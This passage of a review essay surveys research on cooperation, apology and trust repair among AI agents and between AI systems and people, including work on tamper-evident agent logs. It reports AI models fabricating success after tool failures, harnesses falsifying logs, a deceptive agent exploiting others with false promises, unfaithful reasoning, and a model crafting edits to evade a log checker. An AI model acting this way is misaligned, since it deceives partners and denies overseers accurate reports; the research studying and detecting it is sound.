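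| Text before the decision | Qwen | Granite | Gemma | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 4.4 |
| The agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 5.4 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 7.4 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 4.8 |
| Irrelevant sentences, presented as the partner's | −8.2 | −10.9 | −6.4 | −0.5 |

The irrelevant text consisted of remarks such as "The sky is blue." For Qwen, it had more than half the effect of a real message, and for Falcon, slightly more than the full effect. But the same remarks made every model less steady when they seemed to come from the partner. The content of a partner's message therefore matters, but it need not include information about that partner. Qwen responded just as well when its own words were presented as the partner's, perhaps because two copies of a model write much the same thing.

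The latest message made almost no difference to Granite and Gemma in the replays, although messages had steadied both models in the actual games. Most of that steadying effect may have come from earlier messages and the moves they led to.

Lorè and colleagues also combined two standard messages with two versions of the partner's last move. One message said that the partner would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome, and the other that it would put its own score first. If the partner had just made the move that counts as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the friendly message made Gemma 12 points less likely to change its move than the selfish one did. If the partner had just made the opposite move, the friendly message made Gemma 24 points more likely to change. Granite showed the same reversal, and Qwen a much weaker one. The message had a large effect on Falcon after a cooperative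 move and almost none after a defection. These figures measure how likely the models were to change their moves, not whether they forgave, but they show that the effect of a promise depended on what the partner had just done.

### When talk makes things worse

Messages do not always increase cooperation. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents talk in English, exchange only numbers or stay silent. The prompts made each agent cooperative or selfish. In a single prisoner's dilemma, two selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 33% of the time after talking in English and more than 54% of the time with any kind of numbers. In the last of ten rounds, the figures were 18% and at least 88%. English was the only form of communication that led this model to defect more. In a single round, selfish pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 2% of the time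 with English and 53% with ordinary decimal numbers.

The same study also found opposite results. Communicating in English made selfish pairs of GPT-4o more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. In repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more with any kind of message than in silence, and random numbers from outside often raised cooperation more than words did. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how each model behaves to begin with. The ten-round games also had a known end, which gives agents, like people, a reason to defect in the last round.

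Talk can also increase cooperation in a way that benefits a deceiver. Besides their two-player game, Tirapongprasert and colleagues had four agents share a supply of apples. In each round, an agent could either harvest apples for itself or clean up pollution that would otherwise destroy the supply. When one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones, messages raised its earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round and lowered theirs from 2.14 to 1.38. In 43% of the rounds in which the deceiver harvested, it had promised to clean, and the others cleaned more than they did without messages. They could not withhold the benefits of cleaning from the deceiver alone, whereas Ann can stop cooperating with Ben. In two groups without a deceiver, messages lowered total earnings by 6% and 11%, because the agents cleaned too much and left apples unpicked.

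Models from different developers may also interpret announcements differently. In the restaurant game in *When Agents Lie*, a single Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, as if those announcements were commitments, but the others ordered the expensive meal. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned 0.82 points a round against their 2.37, and among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 against their 2.62. The gap persisted for all ten rounds, although the agents saw after each round who had kept their word. When Llama announced last, after hearing all the others, it earned even less.

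## AI systems that explain or apologise to people

Language models also deal with people repeatedly, for example as customer-service agents or negotiators. People may respond differently to an apology from a machine than to the same apology from a colleague, and may feel freer to exploit a machine. Karpus and co-authors (2021) found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether conversation changes this.

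### A repeated dilemma with GPT-5.2

At two British universities, 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Of these people, 180 played with GPT-5.2 and 54 played with another participant. The design follows Dvorak and Fehrler's chat experiment at Konstanz, except that each move always reached the other player unchanged. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Participants knew when their partner was an AI, and they played each game with a new copy that had no memory of earlier games.

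| | AI, no chat | AI, one early chat | AI, chat before every round | Human, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which participants cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Games in which cooperation broke down | 64% | 27% | 32% | – |
| Breakdowns that the participant started | 99.6% | 81.5% | 95% | – |
| Rounds that came after a defection | 47% | 16% | 16% | 29% |

A single chat before play raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than another point. The participants without chat were students in Birmingham and those who chatted with the AI were students in Lancaster, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. When players could chat before every round, they cooperated somewhat more with the AI than with a human. That difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points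 in the last three games.

Anwar and Georgalos think further talk added so little because the AI left little to repair. It opened with cooperation in about nine games out of ten or more and rarely defected first. The last row of the table supports this explanation. After one early chat, only about one round in six followed a defection, and even perfect repair could have improved only those rounds.

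But the absence of errors could explain the result just as well. In the Konstanz experiment, where one move in ten went wrong, chatting before every round raised cooperation from 79% to 90%. Anwar and Georgalos had no group in which two people chatted only once, so they cannot tell whether extra talk failed to help because the partner was an AI or because there were no accidents to talk about. Every defection in their game was deliberate, and both players knew it, so the experiment does not test whether a person and an AI can recover from an accident.

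It does give some idea of how GPT-5.2 might react to one. Without chat, the AI almost always punished a defection. The punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases the AI kept defecting until the game ended. Participants punished for between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds on average, and often did not punish at all. Akata and co-authors had already found that an older model, GPT-4, tended not to forgive even a single defection.

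Many of GPT-5.2's long punishments may have been tit-for-tat responses to people who kept defecting, rather than grudges. In the version without chat, tit-for-tat accounted for an estimated 90% of its play, and 40% of the participants seem to have defected in every round.

Punishments were much shorter, at 0.85 rounds on average, when the players could chat before every round. GPT-5.2 threatened to punish defection in 64% of these chats, while participants did so in fewer than 2%. When the partner had just defected, the player who made the threat carried it out only half the time. These empty threats came mostly from GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos attribute them to the participants, but by their own counts the AI made about 97% of all threats. In other chats, GPT-5.2 typically announced one round of defection and promised to cooperate again if the participant did, which would help a person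 who had defected by mistake.

### When the machine makes the mistake

GPT-5.2 rarely did anything that called for an apology. In studies of trust repair, researchers deliberately make an AI or a robot fail, have it apologise, explain, deny responsibility or promise to do better, and then measure how much people still trust it. Like an Uber rider, the user cannot retaliate in kind but can rely on the system less.

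Apologies and explanations help robots regain people's trust only a little. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis in which Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Each study compared a robot that tried to repair trust after a mistake with one that did nothing. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

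Specific explanations seem to work better than vague ones. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of repeated robot failures, cites an experiment by LeMasurier and co-authors in which a detailed explanation restored more trust than a general acknowledgement of failure, as well as other evidence that explanations work better with an apology. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared chatbot apologies that used a stock phrase, expressed empathy or gave an explanation. They generally preferred the explanation, but preferred empathy after a biased answer. An explanation can help a user decide which answers to check next time, but after a biased answer she may care more about whether the chatbot has acknowledged the insult. People can prefer an apology without trusting the system more because of it.

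Turel and Cui compared apologies from an AI and from a human expert. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary, describes two experiments in which participants estimated weights or rated attractiveness with the help of an adviser. The adviser gave several accurate estimates and then made an obvious error. It then ignored the error, apologised briefly, or apologised and gave a cause. Turel and Cui measured reliance by how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it).

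After an error and an apology, reliance fell by 0.45 when the adviser was an AI and by 0.34 when it was a human. Participants' stated confidence in the advice did not show the same gap, so people may act on an unreported distrust of machines. A brief apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence.

### Whom should the machine blame?

Naming a cause did help the AI in the weight task, and more so when it blamed something outside itself. That excuse worked better for the AI than for the human expert. Turel and Cui suggest that people regard a machine's ability as fixed. A machine that admits to a weakness therefore seems likely to fail again, whereas others may expect a person who admits to one to work on it.

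In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (Kim and Song, 2021), 193 people played an investment game with advice from an AI that gave bad tips and then apologised. An AI that seemed human-like regained more trust by blaming itself, whereas one that seemed machine-like regained more by blaming outside causes.

The 37 participants in Mahmood and colleagues' *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022) rated agents that sincerely accepted blame as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. The study was small and measured impressions, whereas Turel and Cui measured whether people followed the next piece of advice. A user may well like an agent for accepting blame and still check its answers more carefully.

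The excuses in Turel and Cui's experiments also differed less than the labels "internal" and "external" suggest. In one, the AI said it did not yet support certain features of the image, and in the other, that its data had not included similar images. After either excuse, a user should expect the AI to fail again on similar images. If participants relied on the AI more after the second excuse, they were probably responding to the wording rather than to a difference in the AI's reliability.

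This is a problem for designers who choose whichever apology restores the most reliance, because a faulty system can use the same excuse. OwnYourAI reports that Turel and Cui accept that an AI might sometimes blame outside causes for its own fault, for example to keep the user of a navigation aid calm. Once users learn that systems do this, they have reason to discount honest excuses too.

### The second and third failure

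Most of these experiments end after one error, but people who work with a machine will see it fail more than once. The University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained or promised to be trustworthy. None of these responses ever fully restored its perceived trustworthiness.

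*When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover between them. If so, the results apply to machines that fail often, and words might do more to restore trust in one that fails rarely. A few good rounds after an apology give the user some evidence that the failure was unusual.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure. Uber's riders may have reacted the same way to the company's promises. Designers who have not fixed a fault should therefore not have the machine promise that the fault won't recur.

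### An apology that changes the agent

In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) built an agent that changes its behaviour as well as apologising. They call the method Act-Assess-Apologise and tested it on a simulated household robot. The robot earns 50 points for collecting rubbish and returning home, minus one for each step. It loses 50 points on a second score if it leaves a table out of place, and 50 on a third if it runs over the cat's tail. The rooms are laid out so that it can't do the job quickly without doing one or the other. The robot has no information in advance about which of these the user minds.

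1. **Practice.** Before meeting the user, the robot practises under eight sets of priorities, so that it already knows several ways of doing the job.
2. **Act.** It takes a step, following its current priorities.
3. **Assess.** It checks whether the user is upset. If so, it looks for a bad outcome that has only just occurred, such as a displaced table, and takes that to be the cause.
4. **Apologise.** It fills in a template that acknowledges the harm, names the cause and describes what it will now avoid.
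5. **Change.** It raises the priority of the goal it has neglected, and from then on chooses its actions accordingly.

The last step needs no new training. Each goal has a threshold, T, and the robot compares the scores, U, that it expects from its possible actions, in this order:

min(U₁, T₁), min(U₂, T₂), min(U₃, T₃), U₁, U₂, U₃

A later entry counts only if the earlier ones are tied. Scores are capped at their thresholds, so once a goal reaches the required level, the robot turns to the next goal before improving the first any further. A threshold at or below the lowest possible score has no effect, because every action meets it.

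For example, suppose the robot has two routes.

| Route | Task (U₁) | Table (U₂) | Cat (U₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 47 | 0 | −50 |
| Around the cat | 35 | −50 | 0 |

At first, all three thresholds are too low to affect the choice. The routes tie on the first three entries, and the robot takes the short one because it scores 47 and the longer one scores 35. The user objects when the robot runs over the cat's tail. The robot apologises and raises the cat's threshold from −50 to 0. The short route now scores −50 on the third entry and the longer one scores 0, so next time the robot goes around the cat and moves the table instead.

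The simulated robot never learned the quickest safe route, but it often found a slower one. In the layout where it was harder to avoid disturbing the cat, and with a user who cared only about the cat, the robot went from always disturbing it to never disturbing it under six of the eight starting priorities. It still finished the job in nearly all of these runs.

In the other layout, when the user minded only about the table, the robot usually stopped displacing it but often stopped doing its job too. If collecting the rubbish had been a priority at the start, the share of runs in which the robot finished fell by 70 percentage points after it apologised. In some runs it repeated a pointless action until time ran out. Harland and colleagues consider it desirable for an agent to abandon its task when the harm would be serious, but few people would want a cleaning robot to stop working because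 it had nudged a table.

The robot also could not always satisfy a user who cared about both the table and the cat. In one layout, it kept choosing the route that spared the table, so it disturbed the cat and apologised in all 800 test runs. From the second apology on, its template has it admit that it cannot improve any further. It named the right cause 99% of the time, even though its behaviour did not improve. The admission is still useful because the user then knows to move the cat or switch off the robot instead of waiting for an improvement.

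All the users in the experiment were simulated. They were upset only by things the robot had done, and the robot could always tell when they were upset. A real person may be annoyed about something else just as the robot bumps the table, and the robot would then apologise for the wrong thing and change its behaviour for no reason. It would also give way to someone who pretended to be upset. The experiment shows how a machine can connect an apology to a change in behaviour, but not whether people would trust it more for doing so.

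### Does regret matter, or only change?

One explanation for why people forgive machines less is that machines cannot feel regret. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, guilt makes apologies credible. Language models can apologise without guilt, and some agents in *From Apology to Action* kept defecting after they apologised. Kureha, in *AI & Society*, discusses a fictional customer who rejects a robot's apology and demands to see a human. Kureha finds the complaint persuasive because robots cannot yet take responsibility for what they do.

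Some evidence fits this view. In *When Robot (Vs. Human) Employees Say "Sorry" Following Service Failure*, travellers read about poor service, and some then received an apology. An apology from a human employee made them more willing to return, while one from a robot made no difference. But a second study found that robots' apologies made older travellers more satisfied, so a robot's lack of regret does not seem to matter to everyone.

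Turel and Cui's results are harder to explain by the AI's lack of regret. After the AI erred and apologised, people's reliance on it fell more when they were estimating weights than when they were rating attractiveness, although it was equally unable to feel sorry in both tasks. People expect an AI to be good at measuring things, and they seem to have relied on it less because it did not meet that expectation.

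People can also forgive a machine without any regret on its part. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University interviewed people about technology that had failed them. Some spoke of betrayal, but some forgave the technology because its benefits outweighed the damage, and others forgave it because they blamed the programmers or themselves.

On the other view, a machine's apology can count for more than a person's if it comes with a change that the user can observe, because a developer can permanently replace the faulty part of a program, while a person who apologises may slip back into old habits. An experiment cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* gives this view some support. People trusted a robot more when it tried to repair its failure, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. But that comparison doesn't show that a repair is better than an apology.

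In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had participants classify familiar and unfamiliar items with an AI that made errors and later improved. After the errors, the AI apologised, denied the problem, promised to do better, announced that its model had been updated, or did none of these. Announcing the update worked best and raised trust above its original level. Apologising was the next most effective, followed by promising to do better, giving no response, and denying the problem.

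So people seem to give a machine credit for having changed. But the AI was equally accurate in every group, so the extra trust came from the announcement rather than better performance. A company could make the same announcement without updating anything. Participants could check the AI's answers on familiar items, and they used its accuracy there to decide how far to trust it on unfamiliar ones. Someone who uses an AI only for questions she cannot answer has no such check, and has to take the update on trust as she would an apology.

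## Agents that can prove what happened

Software agents could offer evidence as well as apologies and announcements, because nearly everything they do passes through computers that can keep records. Suppose Ann, a software agent, sent the instruction to cooperate in round 3, but the service that should have carried it out returned an error. A record of this would clear her, provided that a liar could not have produced it.

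### When silence counts as an admission

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and a paper by Milgrom from the same year explain why silence comes to look like bad news when people can prove any true claim at no cost. Suppose five suppliers have delivered late, and each has a record of how much of the delay was its own fault: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Customers know that the records exist and that nobody can alter them.

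1. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 50%. The suppliers at 0% and 25% do better by showing their records.
2. The average among the silent suppliers is now 75%, so the one at 50% shows its record too.
3. The average rises to 87.5%, and the supplier at 75% follows.
4. Only the supplier that caused the whole delay is still silent, and customers know why.

With Ann, the argument takes a single step, because her defection either was an accident or was not.

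The argument fails if records sometimes go missing. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as a common finding: people do not reveal everything when they may lack evidence and cannot prove that they lack it. A deliberate defector can then claim that her log was lost. By the earlier figures, 10 of every 27.5 defections are accidents, and Ben gains by forgiving whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.11. If a share q of accidents leaves a record, the chance that a defection without one was an accident is

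0.10 × (1 − q) / (0.275 − 0.10q)

This falls below 0.11 once q passes 0.78, so when about four in five accidents leave a record, Ben should stop forgiving defections that come without one.

Cost can also keep people silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure can survive only if everyone does at least as well by disclosing, after the cost, as by staying silent and having others assume the worst. Otherwise some honest people stay silent, and the guilty can hide among them.

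People do not fully follow the theory, even in simple settings. In laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were accurate on average, which suggests that receivers judged silence less harshly than the theory assumes. Silence can even be a sign of confidence. Bond and Zeng cite evidence in *Silence is Safest* that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings do not display them, while restaurants with somewhat lower ratings display theirs to stand out from worse ones.

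A genuine record can also mislead if Ann chooses which parts to show. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) models a repeated game in which players can hide evidence about the past but cannot invent it. Ann could show Ben the error message and leave out that she had cancelled the order a second earlier. Or she could send her orders through a service she knows is unreliable and keep the receipts for its failures.

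### Who writes the log

An agent built on a language model runs inside a harness, a program that passes the model's instructions to its tools and usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Developers could easily add a hash chain to a log, so that each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. This reveals later changes, but not entries that were false from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and then made the harness falsify its log as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, and the hash chain passed the check in all 28.

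Logs can also be wrong without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects replies in which the model requests several tools at once, and stores neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of its 28 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or for one other.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures cannot show that an agent's log is complete. Suppose an agent sends two emails that its owner approved. In a second version of events, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The signed log is identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only that log can confirm that the agent had approval for everything it sent. Confirming this requires a record that the agent does not write, such as the mail server's.

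Ann has to prove only one event, which is easier than proving a clean history. She still needs a record kept by someone else, and Ben needs to see the entries around the error in case she cancelled the order.

Dai and colleagues kept a second log, outside the harness, of every message between the harness and the model, every process that ran and every file that changed. A program then looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two logs. With rules fixed before the runs, it caught 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 true ones. An earlier test caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions chosen in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 true records. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model, so the log of messages did not contain it.

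The outside log also helped in another experiment, where the harness changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so even an honest report from the model would have been false. The messages contained the same false results, but the process log exposed them in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

Ben may not trust whoever keeps the second log either. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. The receipt records the agent, the type of action, the time, the result (success, error or denial), and fingerprints of the input and output. Ann could then show Ben a signed receipt showing that an instruction to cooperate ended in an error. Figuera acknowledges three weaknesses: an agent that never contacts the service leaves no receipt, a service could collude with the agent's operator, and services currently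 have no reason to issue receipts.

Ann has to obtain her record when the accident happens. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that agents do not reproduce their outputs exactly, so she cannot prove the accident later by running the program again.

The law will make some logs more common. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. But once Ben knows that Ann must keep a log, he has more reason to be suspicious if she cannot show it.

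Zhao would not treat a missing log as proof of guilt. In one example, a company loses an hour of records while moving its storage, and Zhao counts the disputed email as undecidable and the loss as a separate failing. This protects honest agents from bad luck, but it also gives dishonest ones a reason to delete their logs. Ben could compromise by asking anyone without a log to pay for forgiveness instead.

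### When proof costs less than payment

The earlier payoffs can illustrate how much a record reduces the apology needed to deter an exploiter, though this calculation is not a published result. Forgiveness is worth 3.5 points to an exploiter, so an apology must take more than 3.5 points from her to deter her. If Ben also demands a record, and a false one passes with probability f, her attempt is worth only 3.5f. The apology then has to take more than 3.5f points from her, which is 0.35 points when f = 0.1.

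Honest players have other costs. Let k be the cost to Ann of producing the record and having it checked, and r the chance that Ben rejects a true record. If rejection ended the relationship, she would lose 14 points. Ben can reduce that loss by letting anyone whose record fails pay 3.5 points instead, an option that gains an exploiter nothing. Ann's average cost per accident is then k + 3.5f + 3.5r, compared with 3.5 for payment alone. Proof is cheaper if

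k < 3.5 × (1 − f − r)

Dai and colleagues ran tests that suggest some values for f and r. Besides comparing logs, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 and panels of three people to judge from a single record whether someone had altered it.

| How Ben checks the record | False records that pass (f) | True records rejected (r) | Apology must cost more than | Proof is cheaper if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
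| The harness's own hash chain | 100% | 0% | 3.5 | 0 |
| Three people read it | 63% | 10% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 reads it | 51% | 5% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Outside log, earlier test | 5% | 32% | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Outside log, rules fixed in advance | 3% | 0% | 0.1 | 3.4 |

The 0% for the hash chain assumes that an honest log always passes. A hash chain gives no protection against a harness that writes false entries to begin with, and careful reading gives only a little. With an outside log, proof works better than payment unless checking is expensive.

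These values would change if exploiters learned how the check works. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to add falsehoods that the check would miss. The check caught every attempt that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log. After a one-line change to the program, it stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The logs also came from coding tasks in which nobody stood to gain by fooling the check.

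Ann loses k only after an accident, but she has to keep a log in every round. If the log uses up 0.1 points a round, it adds 0.8 points to her losses per accident at an error rate of 1/8, and 10 points at an error rate of 1/100. At the lower rate, she would do better to keep no log and accept the loss from the occasional accident. For software, storing a log will often be easy. The outside log needed about as much space as the records it checked, or nearly three times as much in the form in which Dai and colleagues stored it. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events took up 3 kilobytes.

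Proof compares less well with payment if the payment goes to Ben, because compensation only transfers points within the pair, whereas logging and checking use up resources. But a record can separate cooperators from exploiters when no payment can. At a continuation probability of 1/2, forgiveness is worth 2 points to both types, so no payment separates them. If a false record passes one time in ten, forgiveness is worth only 0.2 points on average to an exploiter who has to submit one. Requiring a record then separates the two types if submitting it uses up between 0.2 and 2 points, provided Ben accepts true records.

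Unlike a payment, however, a record isn't evidence of what Ann plans to do next. If she usually cooperates but sometimes defects on purpose, she will also have genuine accidents that she can prove.

### What a log cannot show about a decision

Logs can show which inputs an agent received, what it sent and whether a tool failed. This is enough to prove an error that came after the decision, as when a computer reversed players' moves in the Harvard experiment. But language models also make mistakes while deciding. Suppose Ann misreads a harmless message from Ben as a threat and defects in response. Her log will show that she chose to defect, but only her reasoning could show that she misread the message.

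Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can store that text with a timestamp. Ben can then rule out an excuse that Ann invented afterwards. He still cannot be sure that the logged reasoning led to the decision. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which Anthropic traced the computations inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning for an answer it had reached in another way.

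In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help others predict what it will do. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, so models seem to have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

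But about 6–9% of explanations from leading models misled all five models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Models also mention some influences less often than others in their reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models hints about a user's views, such as political leanings, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer to them. All 15 models were more likely to follow a hint without mentioning that decision when the hint came from a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Instructing the models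 to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. Agents get much of their information from tools, so the reasoning in their logs may leave out the influences that Ben most needs to know about.

Ben should therefore treat Ann's reasoning as evidence but not proof. The reasons agents gave for apologising to each other were also poor predictors of their next moves.

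### Agents that report their own mistakes

Ann can only hand over a record of an error if she notices the error and is willing to report it. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because a test program had crashed. The table shows how often the models claimed success anyway.

| Instructions | All six models | Claude Sonnet 5 |
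|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 34.0% |
| Also disclose limitations and do not claim unsupported results | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The required form worked much better than a general instruction to be open. But every task was impossible, so the test does not show whether the form would also lead models to deny real successes. Pressure from the user also affected what models reported. When the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, three of the models claimed success 85% of the time under the basic instructions.

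Models are less reliable when a tool fails without signalling it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values with tools that always returned something unusable. The model never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, 45.3% of answers either gave a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding it. Adding one sentence that required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly found that agents made up answers in up to 38% of cases when a tool returned partial data, but mostly reported honestly when the tool refused outright.

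Ben may not catch a false report if he is also a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected 616 cases in which agents wrongly claimed success. Models that judged the agents' work tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

Developers can train models to admit errors. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 770 short examples in which a model answers a school-level question and then truthfully states whether its answer was correct. The wider aim is to get models to report hidden objectives.

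However, later training can change such habits unpredictably. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small model that often admitted its failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. After 20 repeats of the same training, the resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Even changing how the computer grouped the same calculations, which affects only tiny rounding errors, could move the admission rate from 19% to 85%.

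Feng and colleagues narrowed the range by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles, although the small models then solved fewer puzzles. Ben may therefore learn little about a partner's next version from the partner's record of honesty, even if the new version is just as capable.

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Sethi and colleagues penalized honest admissions. Ann may lose Ben's cooperation if she admits a mistake he has not noticed, so these rates may be too optimistic for her. A receipt from the service would at least not depend on her willingness to confess.

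### Why a proven accident may still need a price

If Ann's record shows exactly what happened and Ben excuses every proven accident, Ann has no reason to prevent accidents. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes hidden information about what type of partner someone is from hidden action, such as how much effort they make. A record of an accident can show that Ann is not an exploiter without showing that she was careful.

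Suppose that taking care costs Ann h points a round and cuts her error rate from 2/8 to 1/8. Each accident saves her the 2 points that cooperating would have cost and deprives Ben of 4. If he excuses everything, carelessness saves her h and brings her one more accident every eight rounds, worth an average of 2/8 of a point a round. To make care worthwhile, Ben has to charge damages, D, for each accident such that

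D/8 ≥ h + 2/8, or D ≥ 2 + 8h

Even if taking care doesn't lower an agent's score, the damages have to be at least 2 points, the amount a defection saves. If care lowers the score by 0.1 points a round, the damages have to be at least 2.8.

Taking care sometimes loses the pair more points than it saves. An accident loses them 2 points in total (Ben's loss of 4 minus Ann's gain of 2), so preventing one every eight rounds saves 0.25 points a round. If h is 0.25, the formula gives damages of 4, which equals Ben's loss. He can therefore demand 4 points in damages for every accident without knowing how many points Ann gives up by taking care, and she will take care whenever it benefits the pair.

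This is a serious objection to replacing payment with proof. Damages of 4 points already exceed the 3.5 that deters an exploiter, so if Ann always pays them, Ben can tell which type of partner she is without her record. Proof can replace payment only if Ann could not have prevented the accident or if the record also shows that she took care. For example, her log might show that she tested the connection before sending her order. Ben could then excuse accidents that happened despite this precaution and charge her for the rest.

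Logs record only some kinds of care, though. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (2021) studies a related problem, in which someone takes a risk that goes wrong and a court can verify only part of what she knew beforehand. When the verifiable part was a warning against acting, the best policy is either to excuse everyone or to impose the smallest punishment that deters people who had no good reason to act. A larger punishment could also deter people with good reasons they cannot prove.

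Ben could instead count accidents, but this works poorly in short relationships. If he excuses two accidents in eight rounds and punishes the third, he will punish a careful player about 7% of the time and a careless one about 32% of the time, so most careless players will escape punishment.

### Privacy, copies and human records

The log that proves Ann's accident may also contain her owner's secrets, such as the highest price Ann can accept when negotiating a purchase. Figuera's receipts reduce this problem because the service encrypts them for the agent's owner and includes only fingerprints of the input and output. The owner can show Ben one order, which he checks against its fingerprint, and keep the others private. Zhao similarly recommends that outside records contain only the details needed to settle a claim. But greater privacy also makes it easier for Ann to hide an order that contradicts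 her excuse.

Software faults can persist from one round to the next, and agents that run on the same software can share them. The earlier calculation assumed that accidents were independent, so two apparent accidents in a row counted as evidence of bad intentions by a factor of 49. Suppose instead that half of all accidents come from a software fault that persists into the next round. A well-meaning agent will have two accidents in a row about 7% of the time instead of 1.6%, and the factor falls to about 11. If Ann and Ben are copies of the same model, the fault may also make both defect at once, or lead Ben to misread her log just as she misread his message. A record that identifies the fault is especially useful in these cases because the developer can then repair every copy.

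People can prove accidents too. Figuera traces the idea of an independent witness to Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, which named witnesses and were sealed in clay. Today a late supplier can show a courier's tracking record, and a customer whose payment failed can show a bank statement. Someone who orders through the same service as Ann can get the same receipt.

The main difference is that an agent's process leaves more of a record than a person's. People rarely write down what they intend before they act, and few would agree to be recorded constantly in case they later needed an excuse. An agent has to send its tools explicit instructions, which another computer can record before anyone knows whether they will succeed.
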